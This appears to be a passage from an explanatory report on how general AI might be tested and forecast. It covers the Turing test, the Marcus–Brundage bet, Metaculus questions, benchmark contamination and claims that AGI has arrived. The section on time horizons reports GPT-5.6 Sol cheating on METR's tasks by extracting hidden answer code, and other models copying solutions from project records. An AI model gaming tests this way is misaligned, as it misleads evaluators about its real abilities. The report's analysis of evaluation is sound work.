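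A low score on either test could thus lead an evaluator to blame reasoning when the trouble is in perception. To find out which is at fault, she could present each problem both as a picture and as text. This check is seldom necessary when testing people, but it can change the conclusion about why a machine failed.

#### Where to draw the lines

How human abilities are divided into categories is also partly a matter of choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes a table of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-authored the ten-domain score. The score leaves out six of them, including smell, touch and physical coordination. McGrew's table lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but the score separates them, as do some later versions of the theory.

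Merging the two memory domains would raise GPT-5's arithmetic mean only from 57% to 61%. But its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 54%, because the combined memory score would be 20% and no domain would have a zero. GPT-5's geometric mean of zero therefore depends on separating the two domains, and psychologists have drawn the boundary between them in different places.

Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have cognitive processes that people lack. Human tests would not reveal those processes. For example, a system that could compare 10,000 contracts at once would get no credit for that ability beyond a perfect reading score.

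Human categories are still a reasonable checklist for general AI, because most definitions of it involve matching people. A system that cannot remember yesterday's meeting does not match people, even if no single part of its network corresponds to "memory". The categories are much less reliable for explaining why a system failed or predicting what else it can do. To do that, researchers need to vary the test, as they did when they replaced the pictures with text.

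## Which tests would show the arrival of general AI, and when are they expected to be passed?

Pass-or-fail tests define in advance what would count as general AI, whereas a score such as GPT-5's 57% can rise for years without showing when a system became general. Forecasters also need a definition, because a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2030 can be judged right or wrong only if people agree beforehand on what would count. Researchers have been proposing tests since 1950, but AGI Society wrote in September 2026 that there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

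### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He chose conversation because questions and answers can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* Turing predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

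In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment close to Turing's design. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose the one that seemed human.

| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
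| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score about 50%, because the judges could only guess. Llama's result was not significantly different from that. GPT-4.5's score of 73% was too high for a perfect imitation, so the judges could tell its messages from a person's but usually took GPT-4.5 for the person. A judge who reversed her choices would have been right 73% of the time. The score therefore depends partly on how people expect a machine to sound, and it could fall as they get used to chatbots.

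Jones told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that it was unclear what score a chatbot would need to win. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell said people have taken Turing's idea too literally, because he meant the game as a way to think about machine intelligence and not as a well-defined test.

#### Longer conversations and expert judges

Five minutes leaves little time for difficult questions. Another group of researchers followed Turing's instructions more closely and let judges question GPT-4 Turbo for as long as they liked. All but one identified the machine. But GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, so it is hard to say how much the extra time mattered.

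Judges with expert knowledge can still fail to identify the machine in a Turing test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading model passed a Turing test in Finland, a small language community where a model might be expected to struggle. Some judges with strong inside knowledge chose wrongly because they had outdated ideas about what AI can do. For example, a judge who assumes that no machine would understand a joke about Finnish summer cottages will conclude that any participant who understands it is human. The study concludes that the outcome depends on the model's knowledge and instructions, what the human participants have in common, and the judges' understanding of AI.

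Today's models routinely pass the test in casual settings, according to *RogueAI* (2026). No published trial appears to show a current model passing when judges who know its weaknesses talk with it for an hour or more and try to expose it.

### Making coffee and doing a job

The coffee test requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says the test is often attributed to Steve Wozniak. The machine would have to find the kitchen, recognise the coffee maker, look through the cupboards for filters and cope with a full sink. Robots still often fail to use a dustpan, so they are unlikely to manage this reliably. But success would not prove much about general intelligence, since a company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens to make coffee and do nothing else.

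The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass it, AI systems must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the share of those jobs they can do acceptably. An advantage is that employers already know how to judge job performance. A chess program would fail the test because almost no job consists only of choosing chess moves.

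However, an AI that can complete a task may still be unable to hold a job. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes how the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. OpenAI reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software. A human assistant who failed at more than a quarter of routine computer tasks would soon lose the job, although the test's tasks may be harder than routine ones. Nobody appears to have tested a current model on a representative sample of whole jobs.

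A more recent proposal combines this idea with Turing's. A judge designs a work assignment that neither the AI nor its human competitor knows in advance. Training a model for an assignment that nobody has written yet would be much harder.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

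They would expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks. The next two need an expert, and the last four would challenge the most capable people alive.

| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | No clear public trial |
| 2. Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably within reach, but no trial under the bet's rules |
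| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the New York Times, without invented facts | Promising: Ethan Mollick found no major errors in Claude Fable 5.2's literature course |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Partly shown by Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unclear: almost every model scored zero on GDPx's difficult law tasks |
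| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | Not shown |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays in the same way | Not shown |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries in the same way | Disputed: the closest cases are mathematical proofs |
| 10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that software can check | Close |

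The bet's judges have not ruled on any of these. Marcus estimated on 6 September 2026 that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. He has a stake in the answer, but the public evidence doesn't clearly support a much higher number.

Even the tenth task is not quite settled. Astra's Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have been astonishing when the two men made their bet, but it does not match the written proof, and the task requires a faithful conversion. One proof is also too few, since a clarification to the bet suggests testing AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to convert all 20.

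#### Is the pass mark too high?

A system that could do all the tasks on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would score six, and Brundage would lose the bet. He needs eight, so the system would also have to do two of the last four tasks. Even if one of those were the tenth, the other would have to be a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. A reader who commented on the bet objected that such tasks come close to superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

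Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition of AGI concrete, but the bet is older than that definition, and hardly any well-educated adult could win an Oscar for a screenplay. Failing the bet would therefore not show that AI was below human level. A score of eight would still be strong evidence of generality, because films, law, programming and literature require such different skills.

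The rules are sensible in other ways. Developers may adapt a system to a task, since people also need some preparation, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges decide whether a task is feasible with modest resources, for which the bet suggests $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a system can get credit for a task that nobody has tried because it has no commercial value. Physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen are not on the list.

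In January 2025, forecasters answering the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting website Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance. Only 54 people had taken part, and their forecasts could not account for models released since then.

### Proposed tests that nobody has run on Astra

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, AGI Society published a table comparing the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. For the imitation game, the oldest test in the field, the entry is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from earlier GPT models. The entry is the same for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Executives were thus calling Astra AGI before anyone had published its result on the imitation game.

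Another proposal is the robot student test, in which a robot would take university courses and earn a degree. A language model without a body can't attempt it. Tests with human judges are possible but slow and expensive, whereas a company can announce a benchmark score on the day it releases a model. The missing results don't mean that Astra would fail.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, thinks the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI. An alternative is to require a system to pass several very different tests.

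### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, the site that hosted the forecast on the bet, takes this approach in two long-running questions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four requirements, which a typical college-educated person should be able to meet easily:

1. **Pass a Turing test** of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which no entrant in that annual chatbot contest ever won. GPT-4.5's result comes close, but judges might reasonably want a harder test than a five-minute chat.
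2. **Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge**, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Specially trained models passed 90% on a large version years ago.
3. **Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT**, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages. OpenAI reported a score above that level for GPT-4 in 2023. However, the system may have had no more than nine SAT exams in its training data, and outsiders can't check this for a model trained on much of the internet.
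4. **Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge** from the screen and controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Specialised programs have reached all the rooms, but only after far more practice. No published result appears to show a leading general model doing it within the limit.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the requirements of the second question, which only some people could meet:

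1. **Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test** with text, images and audio. The judges try to unmask the machine with difficult questions chosen to favour the human. No system is publicly known to have done this.
2. **Assemble a detailed model car**, equivalent to a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, by controlling a robot and following instructions written for people. No robot appears to have demonstrated this either.
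3. **Average at least 90% on MMLU**, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject. Leading models have reached the average. The second part is harder to judge because some of the official answers are wrong, especially in virology, so a system could lose marks for being right.
4. **Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS**, a 2021 programming test, at the first attempt. Today's models solve much harder problems, so they could probably do this, but developers rarely report APPS scores any more.

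#### Why one system has to do everything

Both questions require a "single unified software system". Without that condition, a company could put a chatbot, a pronoun solver, a mathematics program and an Atari player behind one menu and meet all four requirements for weakly general AI, though each part would still be as narrow as Deep Blue. To count as unified, a system must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress while playing the Atari game.

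The condition also means that general AI can arrive no sooner than the last of the required abilities. If one system could do everything except build the car by 2028, and robots learned to do that in 2033, the answer to the second question would be 2033. A forecast for "general AI" may therefore be largely a forecast of robot dexterity.

Someone also has to run the tests and announce the results. A capable system might go for months without playing Montezuma's Revenge because its developer has no reason to try. The bet between Marcus and Brundage avoids this problem because its judges assess what is feasible.

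### When do forecasters expect general AI?

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The dates below come from saved copies of its pages, including one cited by Longterm Wiki for March 2026, and from its July 2026 list of questions.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
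| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved ten months later between February 2025 and July 2026, even though AI improved greatly. This doesn't mean that forecasters became more pessimistic. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave about a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by Christmas 2025. When it didn't, those early dates were ruled out, so the median of the remaining dates was necessarily later.

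This effect alone would have moved the median to around the start of 2030. With the first 25% of the original forecast's probability gone, the new median falls halfway through the remaining 75%, at the original 62.5% point. That forecast put the 50% point in October 2027 and the 75% point in March 2032, and the estimate assumes the probability was spread evenly between them. The actual median in July 2026 was much earlier, August 2028. Forecasters therefore seem to have become more optimistic about the pace of AI, although the people taking part also changed.

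#### Experts and executives

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance that most of its members will agree this has happened was 80%. The experts' forecast therefore amounts to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. The definition is also very demanding, because AI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey predates Astra and the autumn's proofs, which may have changed some experts' minds.

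Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI much sooner. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. By May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly earlier, and he has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress with agents. He knows more than most forecasters about unreleased models, but he has a business to promote. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

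Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said earlier in 2026 that AGI would arrive "within the next couple years", as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports. He meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. By September he was saying that, for him, AGI was already here.

#### What interest rates suggest

Investors also bet money on their forecasts. Halperin told Roytburg that the best place to look for these forecasts is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. His rule of thumb is that real rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. If investors believed that AI would soon bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should be close to 10%.

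Real rates are far below that, though they have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. Astra's release made little difference. The MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US Treasury yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases, which Halperin reads as a sign of disappointment.

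Interest rates, however, are evidence about growth and only indirectly about AGI. A single system could meet all of Metaculus's requirements for weakly general AI without making anyone much richer. Interest rates also respond to government borrowing and central banks, so they can't provide a date for AGI's arrival.

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions?

Even a forecast that uses the word AGI may describe something close to narrow AI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from a consultancy, expected the first stage of AGI between 2026 and 2030. At that stage a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. The forecasts look less contradictory when each date stands beside what it refers to:

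| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Competent work in one domain, closely supervised | 2026–2030 |
| Metaculus | One system that meets four mostly academic requirements | August 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI, with no particular test | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | One system that meets four harder requirements, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top professionals in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 |

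The two Metaculus medians provide the cleanest comparison because they come from the same website on the same day, and probably from many of the same people. Most of the four-year gap between them must therefore come from their different requirements. A change of forecasters can matter less, since experts and superforecasters using the Forecasting Research Institute's definition differed by only three years.

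Differences in definition don't explain all the variation in forecast dates. In August 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI ran from January 2026 to June 2030, a range of more than four years for a single set of requirements. This range is about as wide as the gap between the forecasts for the two questions, and it reflects uncertainty about how fast AI will improve and when someone will run the tests.

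The remaining 18 years between the later Metaculus date and 2050 are harder to explain. The institute's definition is stricter about professional skill but doesn't require a robot, and the institute's panel is made up of different people. To separate these causes, researchers could ask one group for a date for each definition in the table. If the group's answers ranged from 2028 to 2050, the experts and Hassabis might disagree mainly about what AGI means.

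## Why can a system pass such a test without being generally intelligent?

Metaculus included the SAT because a system that does well on it should be good at many other things too. That inference can fail if the questions are faulty, if the system has seen the answers or cheats, or if its skill doesn't extend beyond the test.

### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Its 500 problems come from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a change. The model gets credit only if the new code passes all of the hidden tests.

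By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests use a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution fails if it calls the function anything else.

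Even if the other 418 problems are sound, a programmer who had only the descriptions could hardly score above 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its private reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the description didn't mention, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model had evidently learned this in training.

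A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. To measure the extent of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some of the original fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of the description and the corrected line of code. Because faulty tests lower a model's score while leaked answers raise it, nobody can tell what a fair score would have been.

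OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A review using AI agents put the figure at 27.4%, and human programmers put it at 34.1%. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

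OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Cheating and the time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Time* here means how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the main measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times people on each task, has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

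chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%.

A model with a horizon of four hours and a *k* of 0.7 would complete about 73% of tasks that take a person one hour and 27% of those that take 16 hours. Someone who needed an 80% success rate could only give it tasks that take a person up to about 33 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone.

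In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

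| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more.

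Counting every copied answer as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without copying. Counting copied answers as successes gives the model credit for exploiting a loophole, which may take resourcefulness but doesn't show the skill being tested. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

### When the test becomes the target

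Developers can also raise a score without cheating or leaked questions. Programming benchmarks check answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, so a company can train its model on thousands of similar problems. It can also try several versions of a model and release the one with the best score.

Such training may well make the model better at programming, but the model may also learn habits that help only on the benchmark, such as guessing what hidden tests usually check. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use. Test designers have trouble preventing this. METR (2026) points out in a note on the limits of the time horizon that an automatically graded test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training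 tasks to avoid overstating real performance at all.

Models now saturate tests very quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest hacking test. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

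Training toward the test probably doesn't explain this result, because the network was new and AISI had not planted a way in. Rapid saturation can reflect real progress, but it can also mean very little. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

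### Passing the exam and failing at the job

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. An exam can have construct validity for people but not for machines.

Exams leave out most of what a job requires. An accounting exam doesn't check whether the candidate would notice a missing page or ask about an instruction that makes no sense. Examiners can ignore these abilities because almost everyone who passes has them. A language model may have the knowledge the exam tests, which is rare among people, but lack these ordinary abilities, so passing is much weaker evidence that it can do the job.

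To find out whether a machine's test score predicts anything else about it, researchers have to compare the score with its performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its Capabilities Index, which is built from dozens of benchmarks. This is one organisation judging by its own standard, and the models may still be useful assistants there.

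METR found a similar contrast when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). Models continued to improve rapidly at tasks with checkable answers, but they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One new task was to design an evaluation of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

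In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam used data from inside AI companies to estimate the length of real tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for problems such as ambiguous instructions. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

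Part of this difference comes from how each side measures time. METR's human testers are new to the project, and Naam says a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long.

### When a success gets too little credit

People also make the opposite mistake, called the AI effect, when they stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Tesler's theorem, a saying about this pattern, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Many once regarded chess as a sign of intelligence, but after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics said it had merely searched through moves by brute force. Speech recognition was once a central problem of AI and is now an ordinary feature of phones.

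Deep Blue's critics were right that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, since the machine mastered it without gaining any other ability. But someone who counts every new success as just one more narrow skill can never be proved wrong if they say AI is still weak.

Low scores can mislead too. A vague prompt, a missing tool or a tight limit on output can make a capable model fail. In an extreme case, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness. To reduce this problem, METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability.

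Better harnesses can also make progress look faster than it is. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether an AI agent's work on paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the benchmark's release succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. But the newer models also had stronger harnesses, which may account for some of the increase.

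A genuine success is therefore more informative than a failure, because it shows that a system can do the task at least sometimes, whereas a failure may be due to the setup. For this reason, AISI describes its hacking results as the minimum the models can do.

### Revised test or moved goalpost?

A critic who rejects a test after a machine passes it may have noticed a real fault or may just dislike the result. To tell which, it helps to ask whether the objection would be as good if the machine had failed. The critic should also apply the new standard to people and earlier systems, and say what result would now count as a pass.

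OpenAI's criticism of the SWE-bench tests satisfies the first part of this rule, because requiring a function name that the instructions never mention is unfair whether or not a model guesses it. METR also had a good reason to add longer tasks, since its old collection had too few of them to measure the best models. The change doesn't erase what earlier models achieved.

Suppose a critic said in 2020 that AI would be intelligent once it proved a famous conjecture, but now dismisses such proofs as symbol manipulation. He has found no fault in the proofs, and if AI had failed to produce them, he would have taken that as evidence that it wasn't intelligent. He can still argue that general intelligence requires more than mathematics, but he should admit that his original test was wrong and name one that could change his mind.

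### Reading a new score

These questions help to show how much a new score means:

1. **Could the developer have seen the questions?** Private questions are safer, and Google DeepMind's proposed method for measuring AGI requires them. They can still leak when evaluators send them to a model, so METR runs its private tasks on open models only through providers that keep no data.
2. **Who are the people in the comparison?** METR's testers average about five years of relevant experience, and leading engineers would be faster. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers.
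3. **Did the systems take the same test in comparable harnesses?** IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had stepped in.
4. **What did the result cost?** A high score may be of little practical use if a person could do the same work for less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The budget at which the six AI models stopped being better value than people ranged from $0 to $3,300.
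5. **How often did the system repeat the test?** In the same METR experiment, apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. The way a company reports repeated attempts matters too. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions on a test of spreadsheet analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its average score per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%. A confidence interval helps as well: Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.
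6. **Who checked the result, and who could change the report?** METR (2026) drafted the summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that their review did not alter its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

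## Has general AI already arrived?

People who have seen the same test results disagree about whether general AI already exists. Four academics argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that it does. In September, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive suggested that it had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Many researchers think it hasn't arrived, including some who consider Astra a real advance, and a few think the question has no useful answer.

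### The argument in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks wrote the Nature comment. They work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they define general intelligence as breadth with enough depth. Breadth covers areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

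1. People are the clearest example of general intelligence.
2. No person is free of error or has mastered every field, so general intelligence cannot require either.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. Today's language models provide at least as much evidence of this kind as we ask of people.
5. By the same standard, these models have general intelligence.

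Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three ascending levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say the best models have reached the first two levels and that general intelligence does not require the third, which few people ever reach. The mathematical proofs announced in the autumn make the evidence stronger than it was in February.

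Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a page on a philosophy news site, quotes several of their replies to objections, some of them in readers' comments:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models have no world model | A world model only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that answered every question accurately would be intelligent even if it never started anything |
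| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio |
| They make things up | People have false memories too, and often state them confidently |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year |

The reply about chess is convincing on learning speed, because slow learners can become excellent players. But it doesn't answer the objection that models lack continual learning, since a chess master keeps the skill she gains.

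The reply about false memories is also incomplete. One reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge is weak, so a listener knows which answers to check. He finds a language model's mistakes much harder to predict.

Another reader, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in the reply about bodies. The comment starts from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. But when critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and his co-authors accuse them of bias toward humans, although the comment's own definition uses humans as the standard. They could fix this by explicitly excluding motor skills, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

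The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the third step, the inference from behaviour. A machine that looked up its replies in an enormous table, with a good reply listed for every possible typed conversation, would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that behaviour is only part of the evidence. When a person answers well, we also know that she has a human brain and isn't reading the answers from a phone.

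Maudlin's example shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, but today's models are not lookup tables. Nobody could have stored Astra's moves for private games it had never seen. Researchers have also found working internal models in small networks such as Othello-GPT, so how a network produces its answers can be evidence for its intelligence as well as against it.

### The September declarations

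At a briefing for the launch of Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

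Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Brockman shared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Brockman's claim is hard to check because it could refer to any of three models.

AGI Society found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had given a definition in March, when he said on a podcast that AI had already achieved AGI. R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. Roytburg points out that Huang's September post did not mention this definition.

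OpenAI and Nvidia both gain if people believe the claim. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Huang posted that another 400,000 were on the way. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

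Because of these interests, the declarations add little to the published results, though the claim may still be true. OpenAI could have made a better case with its own definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. But it launched Astra without a result on one of its own benchmarks of such work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*.

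### The case for no

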